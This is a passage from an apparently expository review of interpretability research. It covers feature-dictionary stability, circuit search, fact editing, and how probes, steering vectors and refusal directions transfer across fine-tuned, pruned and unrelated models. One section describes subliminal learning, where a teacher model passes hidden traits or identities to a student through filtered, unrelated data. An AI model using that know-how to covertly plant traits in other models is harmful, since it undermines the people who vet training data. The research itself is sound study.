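Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this can happen. They built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but a feature learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

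They then trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 10% of the features recurred in at most 5% of the runs. Together, the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones. The main directions of that part in one run described another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. This fits the explanation, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

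These unstable features need not conflict with Lim's isolated ones. The smaller space isn't necessarily crowded, because it still has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, which is plenty of room for features without close neighbours.

Unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The practical lesson for comparing models is to compare the space that a group of features covers as well as the individual features.

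### Different prompts, different circuits

Circuits vary with the prompts used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D", where the letters stand for unrelated words. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a control set that followed the frequencies in the training data.

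To find a circuit, they removed connections between heads and MLPs one at a time and kept only those whose removal noticeably changed the output. They did this three times for each band with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Each overlap score below compares the connections in two circuits.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit carried to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
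| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an overlap of only 0.37, but two searches within one band had an overlap of 0.39. Since nearly all of the disagreement occurs even within a single band, the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

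The last column comes from a test of what the differing connections do. Makou and colleagues started with the connections found for all five sets of prompts and added those found for only one. The additions helped with the other bands almost as much as with rare words, which suggests they aren't specialized for rare words. Connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

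Requiring a connection to appear in all five circuits was too strict. In the 1.4B model, the connections that passed this test recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more alternative routes for the same information, with each search keeping a different selection of them. A study that intersects the circuits of several models to find their common parts could therefore find almost nothing, even if the models work alike.

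To check whether the method could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two separate mechanisms. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Switching off attention heads damaged copying, while switching off MLPs damaged recall from memory. The overlap between circuits for the two skills was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeat searches on the same skill. The connections specific to one skill gave no benefit on the other.

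The main result held for subject-verb agreement too, but both tasks are simple and the models are small. The result also doesn't explain away the turnover of heads during training. Tigges and colleagues tested what individual heads did at each checkpoint, so a head that stops copying names has changed even if the search for circuits is noisy.

### The layer that holds a fact and the layer to edit

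Two methods can also disagree about one model because they measure different things, as causal tracing and LocoGen do in Stable Diffusion. The best-known case is about editing facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to apply ROME, a method that inserts a new answer by rewriting one MLP weight matrix. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a direct test of that choice.

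The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, such as the country a university is in. They traced each fact through the layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. The score for an edit was

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.97, for example, gives a score of 0.97.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect, but the tracing effect barely predicted edit success. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

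ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, which somewhat weakens the headline number. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

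Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Benz and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation. They edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 so that it continued "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". Tracing would have suggested layer 7, and editing there gave similar results. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24, so the model did not reach the new answer the way it had reached the old one.

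Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the criticism to attention heads and truthfulness. In Alpaca-7B, they used probes to select 16 of 1,024 heads. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made answers more truthful, but adding one at 16 random heads mostly had no noticeable effect. This apparently strong evidence for the location weakened when they trained the best possible edit for each set, because the random heads then worked about as well as the selected ones. Both sets came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were each enough, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

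If an edit succeeds in a new model at the location found in the original, that doesn't prove that the location transferred, because the edit might have succeeded almost anywhere. The original model may still make special use of the selected heads.

Later work has mostly accepted that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends a different kind of localization, which looks for the MLPs where the model first retrieves a fact. It argues that editing only the later steps leaves the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker could extract it another way.

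At a coarser level, tracing and editing do agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two language models that fill in hidden tokens in any order with two ordinary left-to-right models of the same size and depth. In all four, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. The two ranges overlapped but weren't identical, so Park and Jo still chose the exact layers by trying them out.

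### Controls for a transfer study

A study that compares two models should first repeat its search on each of them, with reworded prompts and new seeds for any autoencoder. Only disagreement beyond what appears among repeated searches on the same model can count as a difference between the models. Makou and colleagues estimate that two to five searches per condition are needed to reliably detect gaps as small as theirs, and they recommend keeping the connections that appear in most of the searches. Their extraction pipeline took about 736 hours of GPU time, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

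The facts need to be comparable as well. Tracing gives sharper peaks for facts a model predicts with high confidence, so facts can seem to be spread over more layers in a less confident model. Park and Jo therefore compared facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence. The peaks were still weaker in the models that fill in hidden tokens, which suggests a real difference.

Random baselines show how much agreement or success would occur by chance. To test a location, researchers can apply the same intervention, with the same amount of tuning, to randomly chosen heads or layers. To test a circuit, they can compare it with random circuits of equal size. To test a dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. That model had almost no stable features, but an automatic labelling method still gave many of its features convincing labels. A plausible label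 is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real.

None of these baselines shows which location is correct. Comparing two localization methods doesn't either, since both may be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a test in which researchers choose which weights will store certain knowledge before training the model on it, then check whether a localization method finds those weights.

The last control is a causal test in the target model, and it should match the intended use. A direction that works well in a probe may not be the best one for steering, so a successful probe doesn't establish that steering will work. The test cases should also be varied. Park and Jo's edits worked in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token, but with longer answers, success fell much faster in the models that fill in hidden tokens. These models reveal an answer a piece at a time, but the researchers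 had computed each edit with the whole answer hidden. Including the partly revealed stages in the calculation restored much of the performance. Nearly all the answers in the standard test set are one token long, so testing on that set alone would have missed the problem.

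## Do probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries still work after fine-tuning?

Reusing a probe or dictionary is more promising on a fine-tuned model than on a separately trained one, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights and coordinates. Fine-tuning also usually keeps the number and width of layers the same, so researchers can apply the old tool without changing it.

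Most language models in wide use are successors, made by modifying an earlier model. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then turns it into a chat model through post-training, which involves fine-tuning it on conversations and usually also training it to refuse harmful requests. Developers make other successors by distillation, which fine-tunes a model on text written by a stronger one, or by pruning, which compresses a model, for example by setting some of its weights to zero.

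### The same heads after fine-tuning

The image generator OpenJourney kept concepts in the same locations as the model it was fine-tuned from, and there is similar evidence for language models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, keeps track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". The researchers traced this ability to 72 attention heads. When they replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average, the model's accuracy stayed at 66%.

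They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, without searching again:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. In the two arithmetic models, the old heads alone did better than all of Llama-7B had. As before fine-tuning, some of the heads found the position of the right box in the text, some passed this position on, and others used it to fetch the object. A new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The old location was therefore still correct after fine-tuning but no longer complete.

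Prakash and colleagues also copied the output of the object-fetching heads from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Llama-7B could use the copied activations directly, so the models' coordinates must still have been compatible. This is a reason to expect directions to survive fine-tuning too. But the study covers only one task and three fine-tuned models, and a probe needs the concept's direction to stay close to where it was.

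### A probe for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes still work after fine-tuning, using four base models. Each had two successors: the developer's chat model and a model DeepSeek distilled from R1 using 800,000 examples. Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each base model, then applied it unchanged to the same layer of both successors.

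The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both groups contain the same alarming words. For example, the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the residual stream at one layer over the last eight tokens. The probe was a logistic regression, a common linear classifier. Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompt absent from its training data.

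The measure of success was AUC, which is AUROC written as a number from 0 to 1. If we pair every unsafe prompt with every safe prompt, AUC is the share of pairs in which the unsafe one gets the higher score. Suppose two unsafe prompts score 3 and 1, and two safe prompts score 2 and 0. The unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Tsatsos also measured the angle between the base model's "safety direction" and the successor's. In each model, this direction points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The table shows the angle and the change in the probe's AUC.

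| Base model | AUC on base model | Change, distilled | Angle, distilled | Change, chat | Angle, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The test was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045. Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is larger because the test rounds shared most of their training prompts. A probe trained on the successor would have scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old one.

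### Why the rotation did so little damage

Suppose that in the successor, the average unsafe prompt lies a distance D from the average safe prompt. Along a probe direction at an angle θ to the line between them, the averages are D·cos θ apart, which is 0.87D at 30°. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal width, their spread is the same in every direction, so a probe at 30° keeps 87% of the separation between them.

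AUC falls by much less than 13%. For clouds of this kind, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap divided by the spread of each cloud and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d falls from 2 to 1.73, AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

The old probe can still separate the prompts as well as before if the gap has become longer as well as turned. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0, 0) and the gap is (2, 0, 0) in the base model and (2, 0, 1.15) in the successor. The gap has turned by 30°, but its dot product with the weights is still 2. The old probe therefore works as well as before, while a new probe could do better by using the third coordinate. This fits Tsatsos's results, where in all eight cases the successor's own probe scored higher on the successor than the base model's probe did on the base model.

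In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the successor's own probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores, but calls this exploratory because it rests on four models. In the chat models, the separation kept didn't differ consistently from the prediction.

The angle also predicted poorly how well a probe would transfer. All the distilled models had rotations above 30°, but probe AUC changed no more in them than in the chat models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation.

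The probes have not been tested on every kind of fine-tuning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried successors trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations were almost identical to the base models', so the run could not show whether a probe still works when activations change. The four families include only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, and all the distilled versions used the same recipe. Tsatsos gave the chat models plain prompts without the formatting they normally receive, which may have made transfer easier.

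### Ranking prompts and setting a threshold

A probe that transfers perfectly may still be of little use if it only detects alarming words. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with a classifier that used only the prompt's text, not the model's activations. On XSTest, this classifier had an AUC of 0.728, which was 0.15 to 0.20 lower than the probes' AUCs.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, another public collection, where the probes had to distinguish 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. They scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, a margin of only 0.03 to 0.20. The probes still transferred, with changes in AUC from −0.015 to +0.053, but for some models they were only slightly better than the text classifier.

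AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. Using the probe as a filter requires a threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. At the default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts, because the scores had shifted even though AUC had barely changed.

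A threshold chosen on one set of prompts can fail on another, even if the model stays the same. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Feature dictionaries in chat models

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feature dictionaries also still work after fine-tuning. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of several base models and their chat versions. They then replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting text.

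For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary worked well on the chat model. Setting the layer's activations to zero raises the chat model's prediction error from 1.70 to 10.37. Replacing them with the base dictionary's reconstruction avoided 98.9% of that increase, compared with 99.0% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The researchers acknowledge that zeroing a whole layer is a drastic baseline, which makes the two dictionaries look closer than they are. The base dictionary explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, while the chat model's own dictionary explained 69%.

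Kissane and colleagues found similar results for a small Qwen model, but the dictionary did not transfer to the chat version of Google's Gemma v1 2B. They attribute this to an unusually large difference in weights between that chat model and its base. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* suggests that some individual features may still carry over in Gemma 2B. It also found that how well a dictionary transfers depends on both the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

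The swapped dictionaries also failed on a few unusually large activations, mostly at the start of the text or at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of the total, and Kissane and colleagues excluded them from the main comparison. They then fixed the problem in the Mistral dictionary by training it on the chat model for another 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train a new dictionary. The repaired dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a new one, but they didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

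*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. The base dictionaries did 7% to 8% worse on chat models processing conversations than on base models processing ordinary text, with about 5% due to the change of text and only 2% to 3% to the change of model. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their base versions had already trained on many conversations.

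A fine-tuned model can use the same dictionary vectors differently from the base model. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and selected the tokens where the activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. The base model's dictionary could reconstruct a good part of the change in activations. However, of the features active in either model on a given token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features.

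The overlap is probably higher on the remaining tokens, where the two models' activations are more alike. But feature drift is a problem for anyone reusing the labels as well as the vectors. A feature labelled "bridges" may still help reconstruct the chat model's activations but no longer be active on the same sentences.

How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in hidden tokens in any order. In layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base model's dictionary worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as that version's own dictionary. In layer 27, the deepest tested, it raised the prediction error much more. This is plausible if instruction tuning mainly changes how the model prepares its output. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and Galichin and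 colleagues went no deeper than about 75% of the way through the model, so ordinary language models may have the same problem in their deepest layers.

### Feature dictionaries in pruned models

Pruning removes some of a model's weights without teaching it anything new. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the activation it acts on and removes the weights with the lowest products.

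Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of the main matrices in Gemma-2-2B. In the residual stream of layer 12, a dictionary trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the pruned model's variation, compared with 88.3% for one trained on the pruned model. The gap was larger for the MLP's output, where the figures were 63.1% and 75.0%, respectively.

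A dictionary that reconstructs activations less accurately can still separate concepts better. Gupte and colleagues tested whether they could change one attribute, such as a city's country, without affecting others. For the MLP's output, the original dictionary scored higher than the retrained one on all six pairs they tried, including 0.55 against 0.19 for a city's country.

A feature dictionary can also reconstruct a model's activations accurately after the model has stopped working. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B using the Wanda method. Google's published dictionary left only 2.4% of the variation in activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. But the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer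 predict text.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for the old features in them. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones. In Llama 3.2 1B with half its weights pruned by Wanda, 91% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in the new dictionary, compared with 23% of the most common fifth. The researchers suggest that pruning preserves specialized information.

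A shared random seed is another possible explanation. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 2% to 4% of their features, while dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models, which appear to have been trained from the same seed, shared 50% to 80%. Rarely active features get few updates during training, so they may have stayed close to the same starting point in both dictionaries. Features with a match were also no more important to the model's output than features without one.

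### Steering vectors within a model family

Steering vectors transferred less reliably. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a vector added to the residual stream at each layer, to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems. They trained vectors for base models, their chat versions and Qwen's mathematics versions, then moved the vectors from one model to another.

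They measured how much of the usual benefit survived:

gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

If a model's own vectors raise its accuracy from 20% to 40% and borrowed ones raise it to 27.6%, the gain is 0.38.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
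| From base to mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | |
| From chat to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From mathematics to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | |
| From chat to mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | |
| From mathematics to chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | |

The smallest base model got only 0.38 of its usual benefit from the chat model's vectors and 0.32 from the mathematics model's. Vectors transferred from a base model to its chat version worked much better. Transfer was weakest between the chat and mathematics versions, with an average gain of 0.06, compared with 0.50 when one of the two models was the base. This makes sense if each version has moved away from the base differently. In one case, vectors from another model made the model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

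Some of this benefit may have little to do with mathematics. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding vector promoted "Step" instead. A vector that works by promoting one model's best opening word may be less useful in a model that benefits from a different word.

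### Why probes may survive better

If fine-tuning turns a concept's direction by 30°, a steering vector of length 10 from the old model has a component of length 8.7 (10·cos 30°) along the new direction and one of length 5 (10·sin 30°) perpendicular to it. Anything perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't affect the probe's output, but adding a steering vector also shifts the activation in directions unrelated to the concept, and later layers may respond to that shift.

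Steering also depends on more of the network than probing does. A probe works if the concept is still present at one layer, but a steering vector works only if the later layers, which fine-tuning also changes, still respond to it in the same way. The effects of these changes can accumulate because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors for all the layers together, which may make their vectors especially sensitive to such changes.

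This explanation is plausible, but the results from Tsatsos and from Sinii and colleagues can't confirm it. The two studies used different concepts and measures, and vectors trained to raise a test score are different from a direction calculated by comparing safe and unsafe prompts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) also provides a counterexample. It reports that the truthfulness direction is highly similar before and after post-training, and that researchers can use the base model's direction to intervene on the post-trained model. So steering can transfer well when the direction stays nearly the same.

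### Refusal can change more than other concepts

Du found that post-training left the locations of facts unchanged but altered the refusal direction, which transferred poorly from the base model to the post-trained one. Findings about facts or truthfulness therefore may not hold for the behaviours that post-training is meant to change.

The post-training method also affects the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests. They used three methods: training the model to imitate good answers, adding written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and training the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The direction produced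 by training with written reasoning was the most distinct in every model.

The training method also affected which components most influenced refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads mattered most after imitation training, and MLPs mattered most after the other two methods. Two chat models with the same base can therefore compute refusals differently. The preference training used a different set of prompts, so part of its effect may come from the data.

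A probe can still work after a concept's direction changes. Tsatsos's probes still worked when the direction had changed by 35°. Nguyen and colleagues found an only somewhat larger angle, about 44°, in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, where the cosine similarity between the refusal directions from imitation and preference training fell to 0.72. They did not test whether a refusal probe would transfer.

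Tsatsos's probes also had an easier task, because they detected whether a request was harmful rather than whether the model would refuse it. The base model's probe reached an AUC of about 0.9 on XSTest, which shows that a base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A chat model can keep that distinction even if post-training changes how it computes whether to refuse.

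## Can a concept's direction be carried into an unrelated model?

A probe trained on one model often works on a fine-tuned version of it because the two use roughly the same coordinates. Separately trained models usually have different coordinates, and often a different number of them, so researchers cannot copy a direction from one to the other unchanged.

Activations can also differ in size between models. At the layers compared in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), they have a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A steering vector of length 5 would change LLaMA's activations a great deal and Gemma's hardly at all. To move a direction between such models, researchers first have to estimate a translation from one set of coordinates to the other.

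### Traits that pass through training data

An effect called subliminal learning gives indirect evidence of how much directions depend on the model. A "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and then writes lists of numbers. A "student", another copy of the same model, is fine-tuned on those lists and begins to name owls as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention animals.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector. They measured how the instruction shifts the teacher's average activation and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts became more alike during training. When they removed the instruction's shift from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

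Blank and colleagues then tested ten traits in two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model with its own vector for a trait generally helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait. But steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They conclude that the traces a vector leaves in the numbers are specific to the model that wrote them. This would also explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o can pass traits to each other, since Anthropic reports that the two were probably trained from the same checkpoint.

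Skills can pass through unrelated data too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions. Training a student with the same base model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

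Some traits do pass between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models at matching points in their training. Transfer between different models was near zero after 2,000 steps, but by 4,000 steps it appeared in every condition tested. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) instructed a Qwen model to identify as one of five other AI systems, such as GPT, and removed all their names from the text it wrote. A Gemma model trained on that text then ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases. Preferences for animals and plants passed between model families more weakly, but the effect grew with more data. The study found similar trends from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B, so a difference in size does not reliably block transfer either.

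These exceptions don't show that the models share coordinates. Blank and colleagues note that steering also has effects that don't depend on the model, and some of these may remain in the text after filtering. Subliminal learning is also an indirect test because only text passes between the models, while a direct test has to move the vector itself.

### Fitting a map between two models

Suppose that models A and B read the same texts, giving a pair of activations h_A and h_B for each text. Researchers look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

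h_B ≈ M h_A + b

M has one row for each dimension of B and one column for each dimension of A, so the widths don't have to match. Sadeghi and Becker choose the M and b that minimize

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over 12,800 passages from Wikipedia. The second term penalizes large entries in M to reduce overfitting, and the researchers use separate texts to choose its strength, α. The passages have no concept labels, so the fit uses no information about which texts are positive, truthful or harmful. The researchers also fit a reverse map, h_A ≈ R h_B + c, in the same way. R can't be an exact inverse of M if the models have different widths.

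A steering vector δ is a change in an activation. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the corresponding activation in B changes by

[M(h_A + δ) + b] − [M h_A + b] = Mδ

The offset cancels, so a steering vector moves forward through M alone.

A probe is different because it turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To compute the same score from B's activation, we first have to translate that activation back into A's coordinates:

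w·h_A ≈ w·(R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw)·h_B + w·c

Here Rᵀ is the transpose of R, R with its rows and columns swapped. The probe for B is therefore Rᵀw. The last term is the same for every text, so it does not affect how the probe ranks texts, though it may require a new threshold.

A two-dimensional example shows why the rules differ. Suppose that in model A, the first number measures how positive a review is and the second how long it is. In model B, the first number mixes the two:

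h_B = (a₁ + a₂ + 5, a₂)

In A, the direction for positivity is (1, 0), whether we use it to probe or to steer. To make a review more positive in B without changing its length, we add 1 to the first number, so the steering vector is still (1, 0). To read positivity in B, we subtract the length from the first number, so the probe becomes (1, −1). The table shows what happens to two reviews.

| Review | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score in A | Score in B with (1, −1) | Score in B with (1, 0) |
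|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and positive | (2, 1) | (8, 1) | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Long and less positive | (1, 4) | (10, 4) | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The correct probe scores each review 5 higher than A's probe did, so the ranking is the same. The vector (1, 0) reverses the ranking because it partly measures length. Steering with the correct probe would also be a mistake, because adding (1, −1) in B corresponds to adding (2, −1) in A, which makes the review shorter as well as more positive.

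If M only rotates the activations, its inverse is its transpose and the two rules give the same vector. The rules differ when M also stretches or mixes the axes, as it does here.

### The best probe is often a poor steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using one layer just before the middle of each. Their main concepts were the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review. To decide which directions to transfer, they first compared probing and steering within each model.

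They started with the mean difference Δμ between positive and negative examples, which is the usual steering vector, and then adjusted it:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The matrix Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which these examples vary a lot. This helps a probe, because variation unrelated to the label makes the two groups overlap. When λ is very large, the adjustment disappears and w points along the mean difference.

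The researchers compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions on unrelated sentences changed. Otherwise, a direction could seem to steer better only because it disturbed the model more.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The split between probing and steering was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness barely worked as a probe but still steered the model.

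The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. The best compromise therefore depends on the concept and the test. Even within one model, reusing a probe for steering without checking it is a bad idea.

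### Probes and steering vectors across three families

To test transfer, Sadeghi and Becker moved a strong probe and the mean difference from each model to every other model, using the appropriate rule for each kind of direction. They compared the results with those of the target model's own directions. For probes, they counted only performance above chance.

| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
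|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance in all 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each). Steering kept less of its performance than probing in 11 of the 12. Results were similar for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question. Probes kept 89% to 96% and steering kept 30% to 79%.

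The comparison is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. Before the experiment, the researchers defined 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak. By those criteria, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. In two others, both the probe and the steering vector transferred strongly. Only the transfer of truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma clearly shows a probe working and a steering vector failing. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so an oddity in one model affects many cases.

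AUROC also overstates how well the probes work, because it falls more slowly than the separation between the two groups. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation, which was still more than steering kept in nine of the 12 cases.

Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, so better maps might reduce it. On new neutral text, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations, but on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment they explained only 13% to 47%. The evidence therefore suggests that probes tend to transfer better than steering vectors between these models, but it doesn't show that the models are more alike in how they recognize a concept than in how they act on it.

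### Stitching small and large models together

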